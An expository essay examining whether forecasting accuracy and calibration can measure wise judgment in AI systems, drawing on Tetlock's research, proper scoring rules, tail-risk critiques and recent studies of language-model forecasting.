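# Forecasting accuracy and calibration as measures of wise judgment in AI

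## The proposal and where it comes from

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of future events by weighing the evidence case by case, without relying on a fixed statistical model. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a central bank will cut rates by June or that a ceasefire will hold to the end of the month. Psychologists have scored people on such forecasts since the 1980s, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now make them too. Some researchers want to use the scores not only to rank forecasters but also as evidence of good judgment in general, the kind one would want from an adviser.

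To run such a test, someone writes a question and the rules that will settle it. The AI system then states a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Once the question resolves, meaning that it has a definite answer under those rules, a formula compares the stated credences with what happened.

Forecasting is an appealing test of judgment because it depends less on raters' opinions than grading advice does. Suppose a model advises a family on whether to sell a farm that three generations have worked. To grade the advice, raters need to know what wise advice looks like, and they disagree about that. They can also mistake fluency for insight, and a developer who trains a model on their ratings will get more of whatever impressed them. A forecast of 70% is made before the outcome is known and scored against what happens, so elegant phrasing doesn't improve the score.

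A forecast score used this way is a measurable proxy for something that cannot be measured. Whether it is a good proxy depends on what that thing is.

### What wisdom is supposed to be

A working definition of practical wisdom is skill in deciding well when facts are uncertain and values conflict, including skill in recognizing what the problem is. Two recent accounts, both written with AI in mind, develop this definition differently.

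In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. The organisers defined wisdom, roughly, as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. They contrasted it with making a plan in which each step is clever and follows from the last, but losing sight of what the plan is for. They also considered it wise to notice that one's old way of categorising a situation rested on a bad assumption. They described philosophy as looking for answers by thinking when one cannot observe them, which makes it very different from a forecasting test.

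The entrants and judges disagreed about what wisdom is, and anyone writing an answer key for it would first have to take a side. The top-placed entry, by Rudolf Laine, tied much of wisdom to the stored results of past experience, such as practices handed down over generations. In the judges' comments published in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher David Manley replied that following an inherited practice is only sometimes wise, depending on whether one has thought about why it should still apply. Another entrant, Oscar Delaney, held that wisdom is intuitive and hard to justify, and concluded that developers should prefer careful reasoners to wise machines.

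In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) define wisdom by its function, as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are those that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. They give three examples. Willa, whose children are fighting about money, persuades them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better than she does. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused the loss.

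On this account, wise people have strategies for solving problems, such as rules of thumb and stories about how things will unfold. They also have skills for managing those strategies: knowing the limits of their knowledge, seeking out other perspectives, and checking whether a familiar rule fits the case. According to the article, current AI is weakest at these management skills.

A problem can be intractable in seven ways, for which an earlier preprint by Johnson and colleagues gives short definitions:

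- *Incommensurable*: the values in conflict have no common scale.
- *Transformative*: the outcome changes the decider's own preferences, so that present and future values clash.
- *Radically uncertain*: nobody can list all the possible outcomes, or assign them probabilities that are not arbitrary.
- *Chaotic*: the process depends so strongly on its starting conditions that prediction fails.
- *Non-stationary*: the process keeps changing, so the past does not teach the probabilities.
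- *Out-of-distribution*: the situation lies far beyond anyone's experience or data.
- *Computationally explosive*: only infeasible amounts of computation would find the best response.

A forecasting test seems to cover only some of the difficulties on this list. It leaves out incommensurable values and transformative outcomes, which are difficulties about goals, because a forecaster does not need goals to say how likely an event is. It also leaves out most radical uncertainty, because a question cannot resolve unless its writer has fixed the possible outcomes in advance. It does test how well a forecaster copes with non-stationary and out-of-distribution problems, since a question about next month's news can involve conditions that no past data describe.

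Johnson and colleagues make a related complaint about existing benchmarks for machine metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking), which have focused on whether stated confidence matches actual success. They grant that this is much easier to measure than the skills they care about, but they object that the tasks are domain-specific, often confined to well-defined laboratory settings, and less rich than the everyday problems that call for wise judgment. The laboratory objection applies less to forecasts of wars and elections than to quiz questions, but the other objections still hold. They suggest giving models detailed dilemmas and having people or other models score the reasoning against criteria fixed beforehand, because they think an evaluator of wisdom must judge the process as well as the outcome. These dilemmas restore the richness that the benchmark tasks lack, but scoring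 the responses again depends on raters.

### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, met the same difficulty in people. He began studying political experts during the Cold War, when liberals and conservatives made opposite predictions about the Soviet Union. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock (2012) recalled that nobody had predicted the direction Gorbachev took after coming to power, but afterwards virtually everybody had a compelling explanation for it. If every outcome confirms what the experts already believed, their explanations cannot show which of them has good judgment. So Tetlock asked experts for numerical forecasts beforehand and scored them against what happened for almost twenty years. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

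The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years in their field. According to Collins's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, they answered each political or economic question by spreading ten points over three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose its position at the next election, keep it or strengthen it. Growth might fall below 1.75 per cent, land between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or go higher. Tetlock then scored the answers on calibration and discrimination, two qualities that are easy to confuse.

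Suppose a bus runs late on 30 mornings out of 100. One passenger says "30%" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, since her stated probability matches how often the bus is late, but she cannot tell anyone which mornings it is more likely to be late. Collins calls such a forecaster a fence sitter. A second passenger has noticed that the bus is late on 24 of the 40 wet mornings and only 6 of the 60 dry ones, so he says 60% when it rains and 10% when it doesn't. He is also perfectly calibrated, and he discriminates, meaning that he tends to give higher probabilities to late mornings than to punctual ones. A third passenger has noticed the same pattern but says 95% when it rains and 1% when it doesn't. She discriminates as well as he does, but she is poorly calibrated, because the bus is late on only 60% of the mornings when she says 95%.

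Many of Tetlock's experts resembled the third passenger. Tetlock reported that when they were 80 or 90 per cent confident, they were often right only 60 or 70 per cent of the time. Beyond about a year ahead, they found it very hard to do appreciably better than chance. Over the whole set of questions, they barely beat a rule that gives each of the three outcomes an equal probability, which *Expert Political Judgment* calls a chimp. They outperformed Berkeley undergraduates but not the book's "dilettantes", who were sophisticated professionals forecasting outside their own fields. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book reports that the experts lost badly to the better statistical models, and that more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media.

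Some experts were consistently better than others, though, and their style of thinking explained the difference, while their politics and years of experience did not. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's names for the two ends of the scale. Hedgehogs know one big thing and extend it to every case. Foxes know many little things, distrust grand theories and expect exceptions. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination.

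Foxes also changed their minds more readily than hedgehogs. Tetlock measured this against Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her own view of a country and gives a rival view the other 30%. She says that a coup within the year has a 20% chance if her view is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is. If the coup happens, her confidence in her own view should fall to 0.7 × 0.2 divided by (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 44%, a drop of 26 points. After surprises of this kind, the foxes in the study moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and the hedgehogs 19%. In the example, that would leave a fox at roughly 54% and a hedgehog at 65%. LeCompte also reports that when events had gone their way, hedgehogs moved 80% of the prescribed distance and foxes 60%. Foxes therefore under-reacted about equally whether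 events went for or against them, while hedgehogs updated mainly when events supported their views.

Tetlock thought a good judge should both "get it right" and "think the right way", and updating of this sort belongs to the second standard. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he separates correspondence tests, which measure how well beliefs match the observable world, from coherence and process tests, which check whether beliefs are consistent with one another and whether they change with the evidence. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) also uses the terms correspondence and coherence, and defines coherence as consistency with the axioms of probability or the rules of logic.

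Neither standard can replace the other, because a believer in astrology can hold a perfectly consistent set of beliefs and a forecaster can be right by luck. Tetlock also had a practical reason for using both, which was that experts have many ways to explain a failed prediction. They can say that only the timing was off, that the event nearly happened, or that theirs was the right mistake to make given the stakes. He hoped that asking many experts many questions would average out the cases where such an excuse was fair, but a test that does not depend on any one event also helps.

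The most instructive result is one where the two standards ranked experts differently. Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios of how the future might go, an exercise that should make hedgehogs less rigid. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, so the probabilities experts gave to the alternatives could add up to well over 100%. Foxes, who were the better forecasters, made this error more than hedgehogs did, and their ordinary accuracy scores gave no sign of it.

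Tetlock acknowledges in the chapter that both standards cannot capture all the counterfactual and moral sides of judgment. For example, whether Truman was right to drop atomic bombs on Japan depends partly on how quickly Japan would have surrendered after a demonstration blast, which no event can settle. It also depends on how much weight to give American and Japanese lives, and on whether Truman had deliberated long enough. Tetlock defends the project as a way to hold political observers to some independent standard instead of leaving them to judge their own work.

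The book led to forecasting tournaments with thousands of participants, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock found that people could learn to forecast far more accurately than his earlier research had led him to expect. In a master class published by Edge (2015), he said that the tournaments had shown how to keep score and improve accuracy, but were still at least two-thirds short of a mechanism that could guide policy with precision.

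### Finnveden's case for AI forecasting

Lukas Finnveden argues for applying this to AI in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. "Epistemics" here covers everything that affects how well people and institutions come to know things. Finnveden separates AI that helps with understanding the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) from AI that helps with building technology, such as coding or biological research. He suspects it would be good for the first kind to advance faster than the second, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse that better foresight might prevent.

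The problem is that building usually has better feedback. Developers can run code to see whether it works, while questions of understanding tend to be messier, more political and slower to answer. Forecasting is the convenient one among these because forecasts can be checked against a right answer and scored. Finnveden guesses that forecasting spread slowly among human professionals because it required a cultural change. AI developers would not have to go through that change, since they already measure their systems numerically.

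It also scales. He imagines AI systems writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, other systems forecasting the answers, and a third group reading the next day's paper and resolving them. He worried in 2024 that the models of the day might not be quite good enough to make this easy. His plan divides by time horizon:

- For the next few days there would be enough data to train a forecaster directly, and it would pick up heuristics that are hard to put into words.
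- For one to twelve months there would be less data, but enough to find out which styles of reasoning lead to better forecasts and to teach those.
- Beyond a year he expects no ground truth to train on at all. Developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what the medium-range work had shown about which arguments deserve trust.

Finnveden values forecasting partly for its own sake and partly as a way to learn which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth before relying on them where nobody can check the answers. The weak point, as he recognizes, is applying those lessons to long-range questions. He wants lessons that a human can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly", because these have some chance of holding over longer periods, unlike a very long prompt that happens to raise scores.

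He also says that a system can be excellent at prediction and still be of little use as an adviser. An AI trained to predict the stock market may develop all kinds of interesting hypotheses about the world, he writes, but its developer would see only the projected prices. More generally, he fears that people will be able to use AI's full abilities only for goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to tell whether a company has built a powerful technology than whether someone has correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

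### Six tasks and three claims

Following one decision through helps show how much of judgment a forecast score covers. In November, a hospital asks an AI system whether to cancel January's planned operations because of influenza. The system first *frames the problem* by asking whether the hospital is short of beds or of nurses, who also catch influenza. It *chooses questions* whose answers would bear on the decision, such as whether admissions will pass 400 in any week before February, and *estimates* the probability, say 35%. It *weighs values* by comparing one patient's three extra months with a bad hip against another's night in a corridor. It then *decides* what to recommend, which might be to cancel half the operations and review the plan at Christmas, and *revises* its judgment when the first week's figures come in.

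In a standard forecasting test, the organisers frame and choose the questions, and the AI system estimates the answers. If the system can update its forecasts as news arrives, the score also reflects revising, at least of probabilities. The test doesn't require the system to weigh values or make decisions. It therefore covers one and a half of the six tasks, though that count is a little harsh, because a good forecaster does some framing when working out which facts matter and which past cases are comparable. Still, there is a large gap between answering a well-made question and noticing that it was the wrong one. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, runners-up in the AI Impacts competition, asked for government advisers that answer the questions people should have asked. A score on questions chosen by someone else would not show whether a system could do that.

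With the tasks laid out, one can see that enthusiasm for forecasting tests covers three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim, that **forecasting skill is part of good judgment**, is hard to deny. A hospital that puts the chance of a surge in patients at 5% when the evidence supports 50% will plan well only by luck, whatever its values.

A stronger claim is that **a system that estimates well probably also frames, weighs and decides well**. *Expert Political Judgment* offers some support. It found that more accurate forecasters tended to be more self-critical and more willing to admit error, which are traits one would want in any adviser. LeCompte also notes that people who did well on short-range questions did well on long-range ones and outside their own field. But the foxes' inflated scenarios count against the claim. So does the fact that formal statistical models beat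 even the most foxlike experts by a wide margin, since nobody would ask such a model what to do about the hip patients. In people, accuracy and open-mindedness may occur together because both come from the same habits of thought, but a machine can become accurate in another way. Finnveden's short-range forecaster, which runs on heuristics that nobody can put into words, might be very accurate and have none of the other skills. The correlation in people is a reason to look for the same pattern in AI systems, but we would still need to test for it.

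The strongest claim is that training a system for its forecast score is enough to produce good judgment. Neither Tetlock nor Finnveden goes this far. Forethought's later essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* shows why the claim is tempting. It ranks forecasting among the applications where ground truth is relatively straightforward, and contrasts it with conceptual research, where it is extremely hard to say what makes a clarification clarifying and not merely satisfying. The essay's concern about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimise for it, is mostly about conceptual research.

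With forecasting, the more likely failure is that developers will work on the abilities the score rewards and neglect the others, even if the score still measures accuracy well. A model trained hard on resolvable questions should get better at Ron's job, or at least at the part that ends on election night. But no one could tell from its score whether it had learned anything that would help Willa with her children.

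## How forecasts are scored and what the score rewards

The organisers of a forecasting test must choose a scoring formula before asking any questions, and the choice can change which forecaster ranks first. The two most popular formulas, according to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Both compare a stated probability p with an outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

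The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome x, (p − x)², averaged over all the questions, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, one who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −ln p if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower scores are again better, but the score has no upper limit. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave the event a probability of zero has an infinite log score, and later successes can't bring the average back down.

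### Why an honest forecast gets the best expected score

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its real credence. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark built on prediction markets, prove this for the Brier score in one line. Let q be the forecaster's credence and p the number it states. It expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and of p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is

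q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so stating any probability other than q makes the expected score worse. For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero again gives p = q.

Plausible alternatives fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and x, without squaring, a forecaster with a credence of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Training a model on that score would teach it to round every probability to 0 or 1. Trading profit isn't a proper score either, because it also depends on how much a trader bets and when. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six AI models traded real money for 57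 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on one prediction market and about 1% on another, which makes it hard to judge their forecasting skill from their returns.

The proof of properness assumes that the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event and that the forecaster aims for the best expected score. If only first place on a leaderboard counts, an exaggerated forecast can improve the chance of winning even though it worsens the expected score. The proof also doesn't show that q is accurate, since an honest forecaster can be badly informed. With a language model, what the organisers take to be its credence depends on how they ask for it.

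### Calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions

An average Brier score mixes several things, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in 1973. First, group the forecasts by their stated probability. Then the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability in each group and the share of that group's events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the share for the whole set, ō, averaged in the same way. Base uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). It depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen.

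For example, suppose forecaster A gives each of ten events a 50% chance, and five of them happen. A is perfectly calibrated but has not separated any event from any other. The score is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Forecaster B says 90% for five questions, of which four come true, and 10% for the other five, of which one comes true. B is overconfident, because the actual frequencies were 80% and 20%. Each group's forecast is off by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group's frequency is 0.3 away from the overall 50%, so the discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. B's score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17, much better than A's despite the worse calibration.

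Calibration alone is therefore a weak standard, since anyone who knows roughly how often such events happen can achieve it by forecasting that frequency every time, as the first bus passenger did with her 30%.

The split between calibration error and discrimination depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If a system gives every question a slightly different probability and each forecast becomes its own group, the observed frequency in every group is 0 or 1. Discrimination then looks perfect, and the whole Brier score appears as calibration error. Wider groups avoid this problem, but they make the formula approximate, and analysts who draw the group boundaries differently will report different figures.

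Base uncertainty causes more trouble in practice, because it can make a mediocre forecaster look good. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models were given only the question and could not search for news. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the share of those questions that resolved yes would have scored 0.216. More than half of the Claude models' improvement over 0.25 therefore required no understanding of any particular question. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.234, which is worse than the constant forecast of that share.

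This baseline is slightly unfair to the models, since nobody knows the exact share in advance, but it shows that a raw Brier score means little without knowing how often the events happen. A system that scores 0.10 on questions where 5% of events happen does worse than a constant forecast, which would get 0.0475, while a score of 0.19 on evenly balanced questions reflects some skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov correct for this by subtracting the system's score from the market's score on the same questions. This cancels out the base uncertainty and leaves the system's advantage over the market in discrimination and calibration.

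### Which decisions a score counts

People mostly want probabilities to help them decide whether to act. The simplest case is deciding whether to pay for protection. A household can spend £2,000 on sandbags to prevent £100,000 of damage if there is a flood. The sandbags are worth laying if the chance of a flood times £100,000 is more than £2,000, so the chance must be above 2%. In general, someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L should do so when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L, the cost-loss threshold.

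In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every proper score, except for some badly behaved ones, is a weighted average of the losses from decisions of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces a version of the result to 1966. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes proper scores as mixtures of cost-weighted errors, assuming that each user sets the threshold that suits her costs.

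The Brier score shows how this works. Imagine a crowd of users who all face the same possible loss, which we can call 1, but whose protection costs t differ, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each user protects herself if the forecast p is above her own t. We then compare her with someone who knew the outcome in advance:

- If the event happens, the users with t above p were unprotected. Each loses 1 − t, the damage minus what protection would have cost anyway. Adding up these losses for all t from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2.
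- If the event doesn't happen, the users with t below p paid for nothing, and each loses t. Adding these up from 0 to p gives p²/2.

Both results are half the Brier score, so using the Brier score gives equal weight to users at every threshold. Multiplying each user's loss by 1/[t(1 − t)] before adding up the losses gives the log score instead. A user with a threshold of 1% then counts about 25 times as much as a user with a threshold of 50%.

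Some scores use only one threshold, such as the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Such a score is proper, but a forecaster can change its answer without penalty as long as it stays on the same side of the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines reports of 0.3 and 0.8 using different standard formulas and gets answers from 0.55 to 0.86. A score with a 50% threshold treats these answers the same, but a user who acts at 70% or higher would act on some and not others.

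Dawid and Musio (2014) show in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* that almost any decision problem yields a proper score. The score is the loss that results from taking the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) treats this as the principle behind proper scores in general, since better probabilities are those that lead to better decisions. A hospital that knew the consequences of its decisions could score influenza forecasts by how many operations were postponed and how many patients were left in corridors when it acted on each forecast.

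Choosing a standard formula therefore means choosing which decisions matter, and it can be a poor choice when disasters are rare. Suppose that one of 100 dams will fail, causing a loss L, and reinforcing a dam costs 2% of L.

Forecaster X gives every dam a 1% chance of failing. X is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099. But 1% is below the 2% threshold, so an owner who follows X reinforces no dams and loses L.

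Forecaster Y gives ten dams, including the only one that fails, a 30% chance of failing and gives the rest no chance. Y greatly overestimates the risk to those ten, and Y's Brier score of 0.0130 is worse than X's. But an owner who follows Y's forecast reinforces the ten dams for 0.2L and avoids the disaster.

It would be wrong to conclude that Y is simply the better forecaster. Which of them is more useful depends on the cost of protection:

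| Cost of reinforcing one dam | Total cost if the owner follows X | Total cost if the owner follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of L | 0.5L | 0.05L |
| 2% of L | L | 0.2L |
| 20% of L | L | 2L |
| 40% of L | L | L |

Y's exaggeration does no harm when protection is cheap, because 10% (the accurate figure for those ten dams) and 30% lead to the same action. When protection costs 20% of L, the exaggeration leads the owner to reinforce ten dams that were not worth reinforcing. The Brier score gives these mistakes enough weight to put X ahead. The log score counts low thresholds more heavily and puts Y ahead, with 0.044 to X's 0.056 (lower is better). If one of the other 90 dams had failed, though, Y's log score would have been infinite. One failure is also very little evidence of skill, because ten dams picked at random would have included the failed dam 10% of the time.

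Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, call Brier scoring "value-neutral". In their view, forecasters should make probabilities more accurate, and policymakers should decide how many false alarms to accept to catch a real threat. Better forecasters let policymakers catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. In the paper's rough illustration, catching half of all real threats means raising a false alarm in 31% of harmless cases with an ordinary forecaster, but in 16% with a superforecaster, someone identified as among the most accurate in large tournaments.

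That division of labour works well when one forecaster is better at every threshold. When each is better at different thresholds, as X and Y are, anyone ranking them must first choose whose decisions count, and an even weighting is one such choice. In the same illustration, the superforecaster's advantage also shrinks for a policymaker who needs to catch almost every threat. To catch 99% of threats, the policymaker must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases with the superforecaster and 96% with the ordinary forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues accept part of this point, since for catastrophes they recommend scores fitted to the decision-maker's priorities, such as the log score.

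### Rare and very large outcomes

In the example, every dam failure did the same damage. Real disasters vary in size, and a yes-or-no question records only whether something happened. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguish "binaries", which are bets and predictions with all-or-nothing payoffs, from exposures where the loss depends on the size of the event. They argue that most real exposures are of the second kind and that people often confuse the two.

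Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who says the market will probably go up but has bet on it going down. The trader is being consistent. If the market has, for instance, a 70% chance of rising 1 point and a 30% chance of falling 10, it will probably rise, but its expected change is a loss of 2.3 points. A test that scored only the direction of his forecast would ignore the size of the possible moves, which is why he bet on a fall.

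The gap is widest for quantities with fat tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Say there is a 1% chance that a flood will do more than £1 million of damage. The expected loss from such floods would be £10,000 only if each one did exactly £1 million of damage. Taleb shows that for a standard family of fat-tailed distributions, the expected loss is larger than this by a factor of α/(α − 1), where α measures how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 3, doubling the size of the loss makes it eight times rarer, and the expected loss is £15,000. When α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one of his illustrations, it is about £77,000. With a bell curve, the factor approaches 1 as the cut-off rises. In all of these cases, 1% is the correct forecast for the yes-or-no question of whether a flood will do more than £1 million of damage.

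Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, conclude that skill at predicting whether a cut-off will be passed gives "no information" about the expected loss beyond it. They add that if tails get fatter, fewer events may pass the cut-off while those that do become much worse. A forecaster would then be right to lower the probability, but anyone who took the lower number to mean less danger would be misled.

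The paper's claim of "no information" is too strong. In its formula, the expected loss above £1 million is £1 million times the chance of passing that level, plus the sum of the chances of passing every higher level. Accurate forecasts at £2 million, £10 million and £100 million as well would therefore supply most of the missing information. The claim still holds in practice, because tournament questions usually cover only one cut-off and losses of £100 million are too rare for anyone to build a record of predicting them.

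Tetlock and colleagues concede much of this. The tournaments that established superforecasters' reputation used questions about outcomes that experts had rated 10% to 90% likely. They write that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and neither they nor their critics know how soon. But they argue that we still need probabilities for rare events, because unless we can judge some disaster stories too unlikely to act on, whoever tells the most frightening one could block any new technology.

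The two sides also disagree about whether small improvements are useful. Taleb and colleagues ask what practical difference it would make to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. In both cases, the change matters to a decision if it crosses the cost-loss threshold, the probability at which someone would act. Many precautions against a pandemic are worth taking even when the chance is well under 10%.

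### Do better models forecast worse when it matters most?

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reports that this blind spot affects tests of AI systems. Its main claim is that more capable language models forecast worse when it matters most.

The researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The main test used FreeCiv, a strategy game about building empires. The researchers stopped games between AI players partway through and gave the forecasting model a written report on the state of the game world. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. For others, the model had to forecast a future amount by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

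The researchers scored the forecasts of amounts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, where a positive value means more capable models forecast better.

The correlation was +0.67 for the nearest turn in the game and −0.42 for the furthest. On yes-or-no questions about the same games it was +0.45, opposite in sign to the furthest-turn result. The question format did not cause this reversal. When the researchers converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts for the four kinds of question where decline is common, the correlation was +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with CRPS.

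They explain this by the way the models handle accelerating growth. More capable models recognise the trend more reliably and raise their 90th percentile to follow it, while their 10th percentile stays put. When growth breaks, the high estimate is far too high. To test the explanation, they gave models unlabelled numbers from simulated epidemics and from several real datasets:

| Data | Correlation under CRPS |
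|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that grow, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

Merrill and colleagues found some evidence about the cause by comparing two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, each before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In forecasts of simulated epidemics, that training made the long-range score at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger, but it never did so in forecasts of straight-line growth.

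Some individual errors were very large. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but decided to follow the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

The failure is real, and a benchmark with one cut-off per question would probably miss it. But the paper's own checks count against a broad reading of the claim that it happens "when it matters most". In measles forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, on average only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. The models therefore usually guessed too low, and the more capable ones came closer to the right figure. The researchers also computed Brier scores at nine cut-offs, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual case counts, and the more capable models did better at all nine.

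Since CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all cut-offs, the bad result must come mainly from levels outside that range, where some models assigned probability to implausibly large numbers of cases. This would hurt a health agency that buys vaccine in proportion to the forecast, but an agency deciding whether to prepare for an unusually bad season would, on these data, be better off with the more capable models.

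Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the trend had broken. In such a sample, the forecasters who extrapolate growth most confidently will look worst. They did not test series in which accelerating growth continued, and they expect that such a test would have shown no effect. It might equally have favoured the more capable models, in which case their overall performance would depend on how often growth breaks. The measles data avoid this selection problem because they include every usable season before the vaccine. But the models were given only numbers. When the prompt also identified the series as data on a communicable disease, which any real user would mention, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. Labels helped even more with COVID-19 and made no difference with hyperinflation.

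These correlations are suggestive but fragile. The 95% interval for the strategy game's correlation of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. For the four kinds of question where decline is common, the correlation at the furthest turn is −0.50, but it weakens to −0.26 and is no longer significant without the treasury questions, the most volatile of the four. Leaving out three Mistral models weakens the measles correlation at 16 weeks from −0.40 to −0.20. But the correlation stayed negative whichever provider the researchers left out, and it became stronger when they kept only the most capable model from each release family. Models stronger than Claude Opus 4.6 have since come out and may behave differently.

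Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use CRPS or the log score alongside yes-or-no questions, or else apply the Brier score at several high cut-offs. The last option needs care, because they found nothing wrong when they checked measles forecasts at cut-offs up to the 90th percentile of outcomes. To catch a model that forecasts millions of cases, the organisers would have to set cut-offs above any number of cases that people expect to see.

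## Choosing and framing the questions

A forecasting score measures only how well a forecaster answers questions that have already been chosen. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the US intelligence community selected the more than 200 questions on which IARPA scored its contestants, on topics from the price of Brent crude oil to leadership changes in Zimbabwe. The contestants had to estimate how likely each event was, but never had to judge whether the answer would be useful to anyone. Benchmarks for AI systems mostly work the same way. ForecastBench, for example, gives models questions taken from prediction markets or generated from public data.

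If a hospital's main problem in planning for influenza is a shortage of nurses, an excellent forecast of admissions may still lead to a bad plan. The bad plan would not lower the forecast's Brier score.

The score does penalise a forecaster who misreads the question. Tetlock gave an example in the Edge master class, from a tournament where someone else had chosen the question. Forecasters were asked whether the French or Swiss teams investigating Yasser Arafat's death would find polonium in his remains. Some forecasters with strong views took this to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best superforecasters listed several ways polonium could have got into the body, which led them to higher probabilities. The investigators did find polonium.

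### Questions that resolve and questions that matter

Tetlock told the class that question writers face a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question resolves by a set date and leaves no room for argument about the answer. A relevant question bears on something policymakers care about, such as the stability of the eurozone or Putin's intentions. A tournament can't use such broad questions as they stand, because nobody could agree on how they had turned out. It can include a question about Spanish bond yields, but the answer reveals little about whether the eurozone will survive.

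Critics compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Tetlock largely accepted the comparison. He said that researchers knew a lot about measuring accuracy but much less about measuring the quality of questions, and that his tournaments had not explicitly rewarded anyone for writing good ones.

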